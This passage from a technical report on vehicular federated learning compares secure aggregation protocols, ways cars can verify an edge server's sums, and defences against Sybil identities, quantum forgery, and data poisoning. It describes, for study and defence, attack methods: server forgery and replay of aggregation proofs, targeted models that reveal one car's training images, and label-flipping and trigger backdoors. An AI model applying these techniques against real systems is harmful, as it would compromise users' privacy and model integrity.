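DisAgg was 4.6 times faster overall, mostly because the server had less to calculate. But an ordinary car spent twice as long communicating, and the communication has to fit into the contact window. The communication times are estimates that assume each client uploads over 5G at 16 Mbit/s. Most of the real 5G measurements described earlier were below 10 Mbit/s.

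Mehmood and colleagues also tried treating the slowest 10% of clients as dropouts. Training went much faster with DisAgg, and accuracy fell by about 1.5%. They assigned connection speeds without regard to the data, so the test does not measure the bias against fast roads.

### Who could serve on the committee

A small group of passing cars is poorly suited to forming a committee, because the committee must be large relative to the group and, in both protocols, its members do not contribute updates of their own. Suppose that two of 20 cars collude and another two drop out. All four might be on the committee, so it needs at least 13 members to keep them below a third, which leaves seven cars to train the model. Large fleets avoid this problem because a random draw from thousands of cars is very unlikely to pick too many that collude or drop out.

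Parked cars are better candidates because they have power, time and often Wi-Fi, and they can serve a roadside unit anywhere. The committee can be drawn from the whole parked fleet, so all 20 passing cars can contribute updates. OPA suits parked cars better than DisAgg because its shares do not grow with the model. For a million clients and a million parameters, Mehmood and colleagues calculate that an OPA committee member downloads about 32 MB per round, while a DisAgg Aggregator downloads over 12 GB, or 269 MB with a larger committee.

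The server must not choose the members, or it could fill the committee with its own cars. Both papers suggest a random beacon, a public source of random numbers that no participant controls. This doesn't help if the carmaker runs the server, since the carmaker also controls the parked cars.

Stationary machines run by a road authority, a mobile operator and other independent organisations would be the most reliable committee members. Willow, a protocol that Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare with their own, uses a fixed committee of this kind, though its members have to communicate several times. It is difficult to find enough operators that don't collude. Under OPA's limit, only one member of a committee of four can drop out or be untrustworthy. A later section discusses similar questions about servers that share the whole job of aggregation.

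### How much communication dropouts force

Some of this cost is unavoidable if the protection has to hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, calculated the minimum for a group of N users, of whom T may collude with the server. Each surviving user has to upload at least as much data as its update contains. If S users are then unreachable while the server removes the masks, the others must send at least

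1 / (N − S − T)

of an update each, provided that S is at least 1. With 20 cars, five of them colluding, that is 1/14 of an update if one car is unreachable, 1/7 if eight are, and a whole update if 14 are.

Earlier schemes fix the number of tolerated dropouts in advance and always incur the overhead for that number, even when fewer users drop out. In the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, users send their recovery data in small portions until the server has enough, so the overhead depends on how many users actually drop out. The scheme also lets a user who missed the upload help remove the masks, which suits a car that lost contact at one roadside unit and regained it at the next.

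Preparing the masks requires sending far more data. In this scheme, every user sends every other user a random key as long as an update. With 20 cars and 47 MB updates, each car would send 893 MB, and no scheme with the same guarantees could reduce the total by more than half. All 20 cars must also stay connected until the preparation finishes.

SecAgg and OPA avoid this overhead by assuming that the attacker has limited computing power. They can then expand a short secret into a long mask, so recovery needs only shares of the short secret.

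Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, studied users who reach a server through relays, as cars reach the cloud through edge servers. They proved that secure aggregation is possible only if the surviving users outnumber the colluding ones. For example, if at least three edge servers remain, each with at least five cars, the system can withstand 14 colluding cars but not 15. The guarantee covers messages that arrive late, and an edge server learns nothing from its own cars' uploads, not even their sum. The proof assumes that a trusted party hands out the keys, and a carmaker that also ran the server could not fill that role.

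### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The cars encrypt their updates with a shared public key, the server adds whichever updates arrive, and a holder of the private key decrypts the sum. The method still works when a car is missing because there are no masks to cancel. But if every car holds the private key, a single car that colludes with the server can decrypt every update.

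Threshold homomorphic encryption splits the key so that a set number of holders must cooperate to decrypt. Capano and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption takes a lot of computation, and Mehmood and colleagues say that a recent threshold scheme greatly enlarges the messages. It also needs enough key holders online at the end of the round, just as a committee needs enough members.

### The schemes in a 30-second contact window

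The table counts messages after the car has downloaded the model. Its examples use 20 cars, or a committee of ten.

| Scheme | Messages from an ordinary car | Waits for others | Dropouts tolerated | Collusion tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | 4, or 5 against a dishonest server | 3 or 4 | Just under half, or a third if the server lies | Fewer cars than the threshold, if the server follows the protocol |
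| LightSecAgg | 3 | 2, or 1 if the cars exchange pieces in advance | 14 of 20 if 5 collude | 11 of 20 if 8 drop out |
| BASecAgg | 3 | Until the buffer fills | Same as LightSecAgg | Same as LightSecAgg |
| OPA | 1 | None | Any ordinary car; 3 of 10 committee members if none collude | 3 of 10 committee members if none drop out |
| DisAgg | 2, including its public key | 1 | A set share of ordinary cars; same committee limit as OPA | Same committee limit as OPA |

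A car stays in coverage for 30 seconds after entering, but a SecAgg round among a group of cars has less time to finish. If 20 cars are evenly spaced along the covered road when the round begins, one leaves every 1.5 seconds, and newcomers cannot replace them because they hold no shares. With a threshold of 11, the round fails when the tenth car leaves, after about 14 seconds. With the threshold of 14 needed against a lying server, it fails after about 10 seconds. Training, the upload and every exchange of keys and shares would have to finish by then.

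The cars can avoid this limit by sending the short messages over a mobile network and using the roadside link only for the masked update. SecAgg then works for a small model. With one-bit values, the routing model's masked update is about 19 kilobytes for a group of 20, far below each car's 1.1 MB share of a 6 Mbit/s link. ResNet-18 still doesn't fit, because its 7.3 MB per car would need a shared link of 39 Mbit/s, and about nine in ten of the 5G upload measurements were slower than that.

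LightSecAgg passes the test for small models if the cars exchange their pieces beforehand and stay online until the server has removed the masks. For ResNet-18, it has the same upload problem as SecAgg, and exchanging the pieces adds more traffic. BASecAgg does not require the cars to be in range at the same time, so each has its full 30 seconds to upload, but it depends even more on being able to reach the cars afterwards.

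OPA is the only one of these schemes that lets an ordinary car leave for good after one upload, but the upload is large. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou give 2.36 MB for a model of 50,000 parameters in a system of 20,000 clients, about 12 times the size of the plain 32-bit update. That exceeds a car's share of the 6 Mbit/s link but fits if 20 cars share 20 Mbit/s. The 28 seconds of computation in the larger test need not count against the window, because a car can prepare its mask before it arrives.

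DisAgg's 13.6 seconds of communication also fits, if each car has 16 Mbit/s to itself and the model has only 100,000 parameters. ResNet-18 is 117 times larger, so communication time would grow roughly in proportion, to nearly half an hour.

### Small groups and overlapping sums

A correct sum can still reveal too much. If only A and B contribute, B or a server colluding with B can subtract B's update from the sum to recover A's. Even without collusion, a sum of two updates resembles one update from a slightly larger batch of images, which the reconstruction attacks described earlier can work on. Privacy therefore depends on the number of honest cars left in the sum. In the example with a 13-member committee, seven cars contribute, and if two of them drop out and two others collude, only three honest cars' updates remain in the sum.

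In an earlier example, the server exposed a late car's update by subtracting one sum from another. It can also recover a single car's update from overlapping groups, even when no group contains another. Suppose the server obtains A + B = 8, A + C = 5 and B + C = 1. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives twice A's update, so A's update is 6. In practice, updates change from round to round, which makes the result less exact. But a commuter's car may send similar updates every morning, and the server can average the results over many days.

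A server could refuse to add up fewer than a minimum number of updates, though the cars would need a way to enforce that if they don't trust it. The server could also keep the same cars together in every sum, but then one absent car would delay the whole group.

Combining cars from many roadside units makes the groups larger without requiring more cars at any one site. In the arrangement Li and colleagues studied, the edge servers pass on data that they cannot read, and only the cloud obtains a sum. The sum can then hide a car at a quiet junction among cars from across the city, and adding noise to it can limit what can still be learned when groups overlap.

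## How can vehicles check what the edge server computed?

Secure aggregation hides the cars' updates from the server, but it also hides the server's arithmetic from the cars. A car that downloads a new model can see that the parameters have changed, but not whether the change is the average of what the cars sent. It may want proof of four things:

- The sum is right.
- Every update that the server accepted is in it.
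- All cars received the same model.
- The result belongs to this round.

Take vehicles A, B and C from the earlier example, whose updates in tenths are 6, 2 and −1, so that the honest sum is 7. Suppose the server can prove that any total it publishes is the sum of the updates on an attached list. It can still cheat in three ways:

| What the server does | Why the proof passes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
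| Leaves out C and publishes 8, with A and B on the list | 6 + 2 = 8 | An accepted update is missing |
| Sends A the total 8 for A and B, and sends C the total 1 for B and C | Both sums are right | A and C now hold different models |
| Publishes last week's total of 3 with last week's proof | The sum was right last week | The result belongs to another round |

Most research has focused on how the server combines updates. *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware. Ten proved that the server combined the updates correctly. Only two proved that it had admitted the right updates, and only three that it showed everyone the same result, although the review rated both of these as much easier to implement.

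Verifying the sum also does little good if the server alone uses it to compute the next model. Pasquini and colleagues point out that participants have to compute that model themselves, by adding the verified average to the model they already hold. A car that has missed ten rounds would need ten verified sums, or would have to trust someone else's check.

### Hashes that add up

A homomorphic hash is a short fingerprint of an update, designed so that multiplying the hashes of several updates gives the hash of their sum. Suppose the hash of an update x is 3^x. The hashes for A, B and C are then 3^6 = 729, 3^2 = 9 and 3^(−1) = 1/3. Their product is 2,187, which is 3^7, so the cars accept a total of 7. They would reject a false total of 8, because its hash is 6,561. Real schemes use a different base for each parameter and do the arithmetic in a system where it is infeasible to recover an update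 from its hash or to find a false total with the same hash.

*VerifyNet*, which Zhou credits as the first scheme for verifiable aggregation, uses hashes of this kind. According to *Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024), each participant sends five extra values with its update, and the server adds these up and returns the totals for checking. The check requires secret parameters from a trusted authority, so an outside auditor without them cannot repeat it.

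*Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* later confirmed by experiment that VerifyNet tolerates little collusion and that a server can forge results by combining data from earlier rounds. As a simplified example, suppose the tag is always five times the sum. The server can subtract the valid pair (4, 20) from (9, 45), both from earlier rounds, to find that adding 5 to a sum adds 25 to its tag. If today's honest pair is (6, 30), the server can publish (11, 55), which passes. The paper's repair randomises the extra values. In a test with 500 participants and 5,000 parameters each, this added 0.58% to VerifyNet's computation and 3.46% to its communication.

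VeriFL, a successor, reduced the communication to a short hash per update. It also lets a car check several rounds together. The car multiplies each round's total by a random number, adds the results and computes one hash. Checking ten rounds this way takes about as many hash calculations as checking one, but the car may have trained from a false model for most of those rounds before it detects the error.

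The published hashes leak information. The same update always has the same hash, so an attacker can test guesses, as Guo (2022) explains in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*. If B's update must be 1, 2 or 3, anyone who sees the hash 9 can hash all three and find that the update is 2. Most updates have too many possible values for this to work, but an update from a car that learned almost nothing might have few enough.

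In Guo's repaired version, cars hash their masked updates. They commit in advance to the random seeds behind the masks and release what is needed to remove the masks only after the server has published the masked total. Cars sign each hash together with a round number, which rules out replays. They also compare the list of hashes, so the server cannot give them different totals. The server still decides whose upload arrived in time, and can pretend a car dropped out. Each car must answer the server at least four times, so a round can fail, as in SecAgg, when too many cars drive out of range.

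In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025) attach a tag to each update. The tags combine in the same way as the updates, so participants can check the combined result without revealing their own updates.

### Servers that check each other

Zhou's scheme splits the work between two servers that must not collude. Each car multiplies every parameter of its update by a secret number and adds up the products to get a single tag. One server returns the sum of the updates and the other returns the sum of the tags. The car then computes a tag from the summed updates in the same way and checks that it matches the sum of the tags. The secret numbers change every round, so results from earlier rounds fail the check.

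Zhou measured this with 1,000 users on a server processor:

| Parameters | Time to make a tag | Time to check the result | Size of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8.2 ms | 9.5 ms | 8 bytes |
| 40,000 | 15.7 ms | 18.1 ms | 8 bytes |
| 80,000 | 32.3 ms | 38.0 ms | 8 bytes |

The time grows in proportion to the model's size. For ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, making the tag would take about 4.7 seconds and checking the result about 5.6 seconds. A car can make the tag before it reaches the roadside unit and check the result after leaving. The upload is the bigger problem. The scheme uses 8 bytes per parameter where ordinary training uses 4, so a ResNet-18 update would take up 94 megabytes (MB), although Zhou describes the upload as the same size as an unprotected one.

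The two servers also choose the initial model together. Each sends the cars a random seed, and the cars generate the starting parameters from both seeds, so neither server can plant a backdoor in those parameters. A carmaker would more likely start from a model it had already trained, in which case this protection would not apply.

Cars in this scheme learn how many updates are in the sum, but not which cars sent them. Either server can leave a car out by claiming that its message never arrived. The check is also vulnerable to collusion in the way described earlier for SecEL's authentication tags.

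Other recent designs leave the checking to servers. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), an honest server that finds an error refuses to release its share of the decrypted result, which stops the round. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three servers. Each car mixes hidden check values and a marker for the current round into its update before encrypting it, and can disconnect right after the upload. In the protocol of Del Pozzo and colleagues, the servers verify one another's work, and a car checks only that enough of them have signed the result. These designs suit passing cars, as long as the servers belong to operators with no reason to cover for one another.

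### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, use one to check a single server:

1. Each participant computes a commitment to its update, a kind of homomorphic hash with a secret random number mixed in, so that nobody can test guesses against it.
2. It signs the commitment and sends it to the server with the update and the random number.
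3. The server adds up the updates and multiplies the commitments together.
4. It produces a proof that each commitment matches an update, that the total is their sum and that each signature is valid.
5. The participants check the proof before they train on the result.

The commitments are part of the statement being proved, so a car can look for its own among them. The signature in this design covers the commitment but no round number, so a server that kept B's signed update from last week could apparently add it to today's sum. Signing the round number too would prevent this. The server also receives every update in readable form, so zkFL does not protect against the reconstruction attacks described earlier.

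The scheme takes too much time and data to use for large models on the road. A participant needed 10 to 20 minutes to compute the commitments for ResNet-18. For ResNet-50, which has twice as many parameters, the server took 55 minutes to generate the proof, and checking it took about half as long. Wang and colleagues estimate that ResNet-50 would require 1,474 MB of traffic per participant, which a 1 Gbit/s link could carry in 12 seconds. At 40 Mbit/s, which only a tenth of the 5G upload measurements described earlier reached, the transfer would take nearly five minutes.

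In a second version, the computers that maintain a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can alter) check the proof, and participants only look up a hash of the result. The cars no longer have to check the proof, but they still have to make the commitments. An entry takes about 15 minutes to become final on Ethereum and about an hour on Bitcoin, so a car would learn the outcome long after it had passed the roadside unit.

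Wu and colleagues report far less overhead for zkFL in their 2026 tests of Nautilus. Training ResNet-18 with 50 simulated vehicles took 5,853 seconds with zkFL and 4,682 with plain averaging. The extra 1,171 seconds for the whole run is about what one participant needed for a single round's commitments in the original tests. Faster hardware may explain part of the lower overhead. But the commitments should have roughly tripled the data sent, and it grew by less than 0.1%, so the comparison probably used a much lighter version of zkFL.

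### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, can provide evidence with less computation through a procedure called remote attestation. The car sends a random number. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it together with that number. The car then compares the fingerprint with that of the published aggregation program, and the random number shows that the answer is new.

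Attestation proves which program is running but not which messages it received. The operator's ordinary software still delivers those messages, so it can withhold a car's update from the protected program.

Because the protected part of the server has limited memory, some designs do the heavy work outside it. In V-FLEX, a 2025 system that Rizzini and colleagues review, the ordinary part of the server adds up encrypted updates, while the protected part checks integrity tags and guards the keys. In OPSA, another 2025 scheme, it reportedly takes 33 milliseconds to make a tag for a 20,000-parameter model and 32 to check one. Zhou took these figures from the OPSA paper because he did not have the hardware to test them.

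The evidence is only as reliable as the chip. Rizzini and colleagues note that attacks on processor design often weaken the chip's protection. A server in a roadside cabinet is also exposed to physical tampering, including by its operator, who has a key to the cabinet and might want to cheat.

The table compares the methods on the four questions.

| Method | Is the sum right? | Is every accepted update in it? | Same model for all? | Right round? | Main cost to the car |
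|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyNet | Yes, without collusion | Not shown | Not shown | No, replays can pass | Extra values sent with each update |
| VeriFL, repaired | Yes | Only for cars the server admits to hearing from | Yes, for cars that stay to compare | Yes | At least four messages |
| Zhou's two servers | Yes, without collusion | No, the car learns only the number of updates | Yes, without collusion | Yes | An upload of 8 bytes per parameter |
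| zkFL | Yes | A car can look for its own commitment | In the blockchain version | Not as described | Minutes of computation and a much larger upload |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the chip is sound | No, the operator can withhold messages | If the program signs one model per round | Yes | Little |

### Different models for different cars

As an earlier section showed, a server can expose one car's update by sending every other car a model that always produces an update of zero. The targeted car could verify that the sum is correct, the list is complete and the round is the right one, and still lose its privacy. All cars must therefore receive the same model, both to protect privacy and to train correctly.

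Pasquini and colleagues produce the zero updates by exploiting the ReLU, a common building block that outputs zero whenever its input is zero or negative. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its added constants to zero or less, the layer outputs zero for every image. Small changes to the weights don't change the output, so the gradient is also zero. The attack takes only one round.

The cars that receive the altered model can detect that they have learned nothing and withdraw. That protects A, because the server is left with too few participants to complete the secure sum. But another attack is almost undetectable, because the server suppresses only two parameters in the other cars' models. In the target's model, it trains those two parameters to respond only when a chosen image is in the training batch. If the sum for those parameters is not zero, the target probably has that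 image.

In tests on small photographs, this attack was about 99% accurate with batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% accurate in the worst case. It never missed an image that was in the batch, and its errors were false matches caused by similar-looking pictures. A server might use it to check whether a particular car had filmed a particular house, though nobody appears to have tested it on road scenes.

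Pasquini and colleagues propose two defences:

- Each car signs a fingerprint of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. A car stops if any fingerprint differs from its own. This adds an exchange of messages, although SecAgg can combine it with the exchange of keys.
- Each pair of cars derives its mask from the model as well as from their shared secret. If A and B hold the same model, A adds 37 and B subtracts 37. If B's model is different, B subtracts some other number, such as 52, and the sum is meaningless. This needs no extra messages.

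The second defence suits short contact windows better, but it works only where masks cancel in pairs, so it can't be used with LightSecAgg or OPA. In OPA, each car could instead send the fingerprint with its encrypted shares, and the committee could add up only the shares whose fingerprints match. Both proposed defences require cars to know one another's public keys; otherwise the server could invent the other participants.

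Adding noise is a weaker remedy. If the server is responsible for adding it, a dishonest server can leave it out. If the cars add it themselves, the noise still blurs the result, but whatever the server learns is now about one known car.

Pasquini and colleagues called preventing the attack an open problem in 2021 for asynchronous training, where cars hold different versions of the model anyway. In a 2025 survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues still list the attack and recommend checking that participants hold the same model.

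### Nautilus and random audits

Nautilus, the vehicle framework by Wu and colleagues, checks a different part of the process. It makes the roadside unit's instructions and the cars' obedience to them open to audit, but it does not prove the sum. A round works like this:

1. The roadside unit draws up a schedule. For each car, it sets the number of passes over the local data, the share of the update's entries to send and the number of bits for each.
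2. It records a hash of the schedule on a blockchain before sending the schedule out, so it cannot change or deny its instructions later.
3. Each car trains, uploads its update and records a fingerprint of it with the settings it claims to have used.
4. The blockchain compares these settings with the schedule and provisionally accepts the updates that match.
5. It picks 5% of the updates at random, and those cars must supply a zero-knowledge proof that they followed the schedule.
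6. If a proof fails, the system discards the update and lowers the car's reputation score. Serious cases lead to exclusion.

The proof is small because it covers only a counter of training passes, a hash of the entries sent and the number of bits. It does not reproduce any training. As the paper describes it, the proof does not appear to stop a car from setting the counter correctly and uploading random numbers in the right format.

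Wu and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a car that cheats in every round as

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^R

where p is the share of updates audited and R is the number of rounds. With p = 5% and 100 rounds, the chance is 99.4%, as they report. Passing cars take part in far fewer rounds:

| Rounds in which the car cheats | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
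| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A commuter who passes the unit twice each working day would reach 100 rounds after ten weeks, but a visitor might never be audited. Catching a cheat within ten rounds with the same 99.4% certainty would require auditing about 40% of all updates, or eight of 20 cars per round. The audit record also has to be linked across a car's temporary identities, which raises the tracking problem described earlier.

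The paper's results for groups of attackers look better than they are. With five cheating vehicles among 50, it reports 100% detection after an average of 4.4 rounds. The formula gives that average for catching any one of the five, which leaves the other four undetected. A single vehicle that cheated only in every third round would have an 82% chance of being caught over 100 rounds. The 100,000 simulated trials agree closely with the formula, but they appear to rest on the assumption that an audit always exposes cheating, and that assumption most needs testing.

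The training tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18:

| Simulated vehicles | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, Nautilus | Training time, plain averaging | Training time, Nautilus | Data sent, plain averaging | Data sent, Nautilus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 1,624 s | 985 s | 22.2 GB | 4.2 GB |
| 30 | 81.2% | 80.1% | 2,896 s | 1,354 s | 32.7 GB | 6.2 GB |
| 50 | 80.5% | 79.1% | 4,682 s | 1,876 s | 68.1 GB | 11.4 GB |

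These savings come from compression and from matching the work to each car's hardware, not from the audits. Every available vehicle took part in every round, and none moved. The system estimates how long each car will stay connected, but the formula that sets workloads does not use the estimate.

Wu and colleagues give no measurement to support the proof time of three to five seconds mentioned earlier. They report that blockchain operations take 158 milliseconds of a 9.9-second round with ten vehicles. Waiting for a proof would make the round a third to a half longer.

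### After a failed check

Most schemes respond to a failed check only by stopping. A participant in the repaired VeriFL leaves the protocol without a result, and zkFL's participants halt training. A car can do the same by keeping its old model and refusing to upload again. But it cannot take back the update it has already sent, and cars that have not run the check may go on using the false model. Stopping also lets a malicious server disrupt training simply by sending a wrong result.

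To prove to anyone else that the server returned a false result, a car needs evidence that an outsider can verify. If the server signs each model together with the round number and the list of contributors, a car that receives a false result has a signed record of it. Two cars that receive different signed models for the same round can prove that the server was inconsistent. VerifyNet makes such proof harder because its check depends on secret parameters, so an outsider cannot repeat it.

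It is harder for a car to prove that the server left out its update. The car needs a signed receipt for its upload, because otherwise the server can claim that the upload never arrived. Del Pozzo and colleagues avoid this dispute by randomly assigning participants to servers in every round, so that no dishonest server can permanently exclude a participant. Cars already change roadside units as they drive, but this doesn't help if one operator runs all the units.

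No published scheme for vehicles appears to name a body that would receive a car's evidence against a roadside unit, decide who was at fault and order the operator to withdraw a model. A road authority could do this unless it ran the roadside units itself. Nautilus penalises vehicles automatically but describes no penalty for roadside units, even though it treats them as untrusted. VerifiableFL, another 2025 system in the review by Rizzini and colleagues, has an outside auditor inspect the records after training, but it relies on a type of protected hardware that is not yet on sale. Complaining would also reduce the car's privacy, because a signed receipt shows which unit it passed and when.

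## How can false vehicles and harmful updates be kept out?

An edge server should accept updates only from real vehicles and limit the harm that a real vehicle can do with a false update. Vehicle certificates help greatly in keeping out false vehicles, but they do little to limit harmful updates, because a registered car can still train on false labels.

### Certificates and pseudonyms

A car identifies itself by digitally signing its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A trusted authority confirms that the public key belongs to a registered vehicle by signing a short file called a certificate. Cars that broadcast safety messages already carry certificates, which an edge server could also accept.

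Anyone with a few radio receivers could easily follow a car that used one certificate for years by logging where it appeared. Vehicle systems therefore give each car a long-term certificate, which it shows only to the authorities, and a supply of short-lived certificates under pseudonyms for use on the road. In the US design, the Security Credential Management System, a car typically gets 20 pseudonym certificates that are all valid for the same week, and it switches between them every few minutes. Several organisations each hold only part of the records, so no single one can connect a pseudonym to a car.

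When a car misbehaves, the authorities have to withdraw all its remaining certificates at once. In the US design, they publish a short seed from which every receiver can calculate the codes on that car's current and future certificates. The seed does not reveal the pseudonyms the car used in earlier weeks. European authorities mainly refuse to issue new pseudonyms, and the car can keep using the ones it holds until they expire.

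These systems deal with false safety messages, which often leave clear evidence, such as a car's claim to be where a building stands. A harmful model update is harder to report because it is a long list of numbers that an honest car on an unusual road might also produce.

### One attacker with many names

Many defences depend on most cars being honest. Suppose four honest cars report changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 to a parameter, and an attacker reports 10. The average is 2.16, but the median (the middle value in sorted order) is 0.2, so a server that uses the median ignores the attacker. If the attacker sends the same number under five names, the server receives nine reports and the median is 10.

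Pseudonyms make this Sybil attack easier. A car with 20 valid pseudonyms can pose as 20 cars, which gives it a majority over 19 honest ones. A tamper-resistant chip in the car can stop it from using two pseudonyms at once, but an owner who extracts the keys from the chip can bypass this limit.

Anonymous credentials offer a stronger remedy. For each round, the car computes a tag from its secret key and the round number, and proves in zero knowledge that the key belongs to a registered vehicle. A car that enters the same round twice produces the same tag, so the server rejects the second update. The tag changes each round, so the server cannot link a car's tags across rounds. None of the vehicular studies discussed below uses such credentials.

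### Reputation needs a lasting identity

A tag that changes every round also stops the server from identifying cars that have sent harmful updates before, which reputation schemes need to do. FedTrident, the defence against false road-condition labels described earlier, records each car's past contributions. FoolsGold, one of 14 aggregation rules that Mia and Amini tested in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (2025), compares participants' update histories. It gives less weight to participants whose updates keep pointing in the same direction as one another's, which is typical of one attacker using many identities.

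A server that can recognise a car from one round to the next can also track it, which pseudonyms are meant to prevent. But if the server cannot recognise cars, one that sent false updates gets a clean record whenever it changes pseudonym. The server could give little weight to updates from new pseudonyms, but then every honest car would also lose its influence each time it changed pseudonym.

One compromise is for the certificate authority to keep each car's score. A roadside unit would report a suspicious pseudonym, the authority would work out which car it belonged to, and the car's next certificates would carry a coarse grade such as "good standing". The unit would see only the grade, which reveals little if most cars share it. However, the authority would have to link pseudonyms routinely, whereas the US design allows this only during misbehaviour investigations. The reports would also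 show the authority where the car had been, unless they omitted locations. A server may also be able to recognise cars from their updates anyway, as an earlier section described.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Vehicle certificates use elliptic-curve signatures, which are only 64 bytes long. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate a car's private key from its public key and sign updates in that car's name. Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve, but these signatures are larger.

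Salehi and colleagues compared three of them in their routing simulation. ML-DSA and Falcon rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. A one-bit update for the routing model's 29,653 parameters takes up about 3.7 kilobytes, and the signature comes on top:

| Signature | Size | Compared with the update | Whole upload | Attempts that succeeded | Delivered after retries |
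|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-512 | About 655 bytes | 18% | 6.89 kB | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 65% | 8.65 kB | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 17,088 bytes | 461% | 23.34 kB | 48.2% | 93.1% |

With 32-bit updates, the choice of signature hardly mattered because the model made up most of the message. Between 30% and 33% of attempts succeeded with each of the three signatures. Each combination ran only once, for 30 rounds, so the small gap between Falcon and ML-DSA may be due to chance.

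The signature covers the model data, the sender's name, the round number and the direction of the transfer, so an attacker cannot replay a recorded upload in a later round. But the sender's name lets the roadside unit identify each car over time, because the simulation assumes that each car registers one key before training and keeps it.

A car that used pseudonyms would also have to send its current certificate, which contains a public key and the authority's signature. With ML-DSA-44, the key takes 1,312 bytes and the signature 2,420, which together are as large as the update itself. A Falcon-512 certificate would add about 1.6 kilobytes, and an SLH-DSA certificate about 17 kilobytes. The car could save contact time by sending the certificate ahead over a mobile network.

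### The state of the standards

The main vehicle standards, IEEE 1609.2 in the United States and ETSI TS 103 097 in Europe, use elliptic-curve signatures, so switching to post-quantum signatures will require changing both. Salehi and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, published two post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024 and has selected Falcon as the basis for another.

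ML-DSA and Falcon both rely on structured lattice problems, so a single advance in solving them could weaken both. SLH-DSA would remain secure even if lattice cryptography were completely broken, but it caused half of the simulated upload attempts to fail.

Quantum-resistant encryption is more urgent than quantum-resistant signatures in one respect. Someone who records encrypted updates today could decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists, whereas a signature forged in 2040 cannot change a training round that ended in 2026. But a car sold now may still be on the road in 2040, so it needs to be able to accept new signature methods through a software update.

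### Poisoned data and backdoors

A valid signature shows which car sent an update but does not verify the data used to compute it. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker trains the model to make one particular mistake, such as classifying a wet road as dry. A backdoor causes the mistake only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a sticker on a road sign. Ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor because they lack the trigger.

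Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, tried both on a model that detects floods of malicious safety messages. They simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of them with data, which averaged models with their neighbours and had no edge server. In the targeted attack, they changed "malicious" labels to "benign" in the training data of the best-connected vehicles. The table shows the share of malicious messages that the shared model then missed:

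| Vehicles attacked | Half of the malicious labels changed | All of them changed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46% | 55% |
| 47 | 55% | 67% |
| 70 | 68% | 85% |

This report corrects an apparent misprint in the paper, which lists the 67% and 68% in columns where the shares don't add up to 100%. For comparison, a vehicle that trained alone on clean data missed 23%.

The backdoor needed far fewer altered messages. Demir and colleagues set the position in some malicious training messages to a fixed point, the trigger, and labelled them "benign". When a vehicle trained alone, altering 3% of its messages let 83% of malicious messages with the trigger pass, and altering 20% let all of them pass. Even with 20% altered, the vehicle missed 27% of malicious messages without the trigger, the same as before the attack. Averaging with other vehicles weakened the backdoor. It worked slightly more than 20% of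 the time when ten vehicles were attacked, and reached 90% only when 70 were attacked.

The clean-label attack by Sagduyu and colleagues, described earlier, alters messages but keeps their labels. The attacker picks the features that matter most to the model and overwrites them with values above the 99th percentile for malicious messages.

### Cleaning the data inside the car

Demir and colleagues' defence against changed labels sorts each vehicle's messages into two clusters and flags those labelled "benign" that lie closer to the malicious cluster. It caught 78% of the poisoned messages but also flagged 27% of the honest ones. The test set had 1,582 messages, 443 of them poisoned. At those rates, the defence would flag about 346 poisoned messages and up to 308 honest ones, so nearly half of the messages it removed could be honest.

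To find backdoors, one method divides each position's distance from the median by 1.48 times the median of those distances, then removes any position that scores above 2. If five positions along a road are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 17, with a median of 1. The position 20 scores about 11.5 and is removed, while the position 1 scores about 1.3 and is kept. The method improved detection of malicious messages by 38.8% on average.

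Sagduyu and colleagues look for five signs that a message labelled "benign" is suspicious:

- Its features are closer to the malicious average than to the benign one.
- Several of its values are extreme.
- Many of the 11 most similar messages are malicious.
- The model disagrees with the label.
- The data contain near-identical copies of the message.

The defence relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and deletes some of the others. Attack success stayed low as the number of attacked vehicles rose, and accuracy on clean messages did not fall. The last sign of a suspicious message works because this attack writes the same values into every message it alters, so an attacker who varied the values slightly would avoid it.

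All these defences run on the vehicle's own data before training. They can protect a car when an outsider has corrupted its data, for example by broadcasting false messages, but an attacker who controls the car can switch them off.

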